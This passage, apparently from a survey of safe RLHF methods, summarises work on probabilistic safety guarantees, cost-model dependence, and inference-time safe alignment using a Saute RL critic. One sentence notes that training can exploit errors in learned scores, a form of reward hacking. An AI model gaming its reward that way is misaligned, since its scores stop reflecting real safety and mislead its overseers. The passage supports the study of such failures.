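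*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and builds on the method to provide one. The guarantee would address uncertainty about average harm, but a model that meets the limit on average can still produce rare, severe responses. The guarantee also depends on the cost model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts, because training can exploit errors in learned scores.

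*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims to keep each response safe with probability one, a requirement that Dai and colleagues relaxed, so a safe response cannot make up for a harmful one. Instead of using a Lagrange multiplier, it adapts *Saute RL*, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state. Its critic works with the language model's internal representations instead of the text, so the critic can be small enough to guide the model as it writes. The guarantee covers only harm that the cost function detects.
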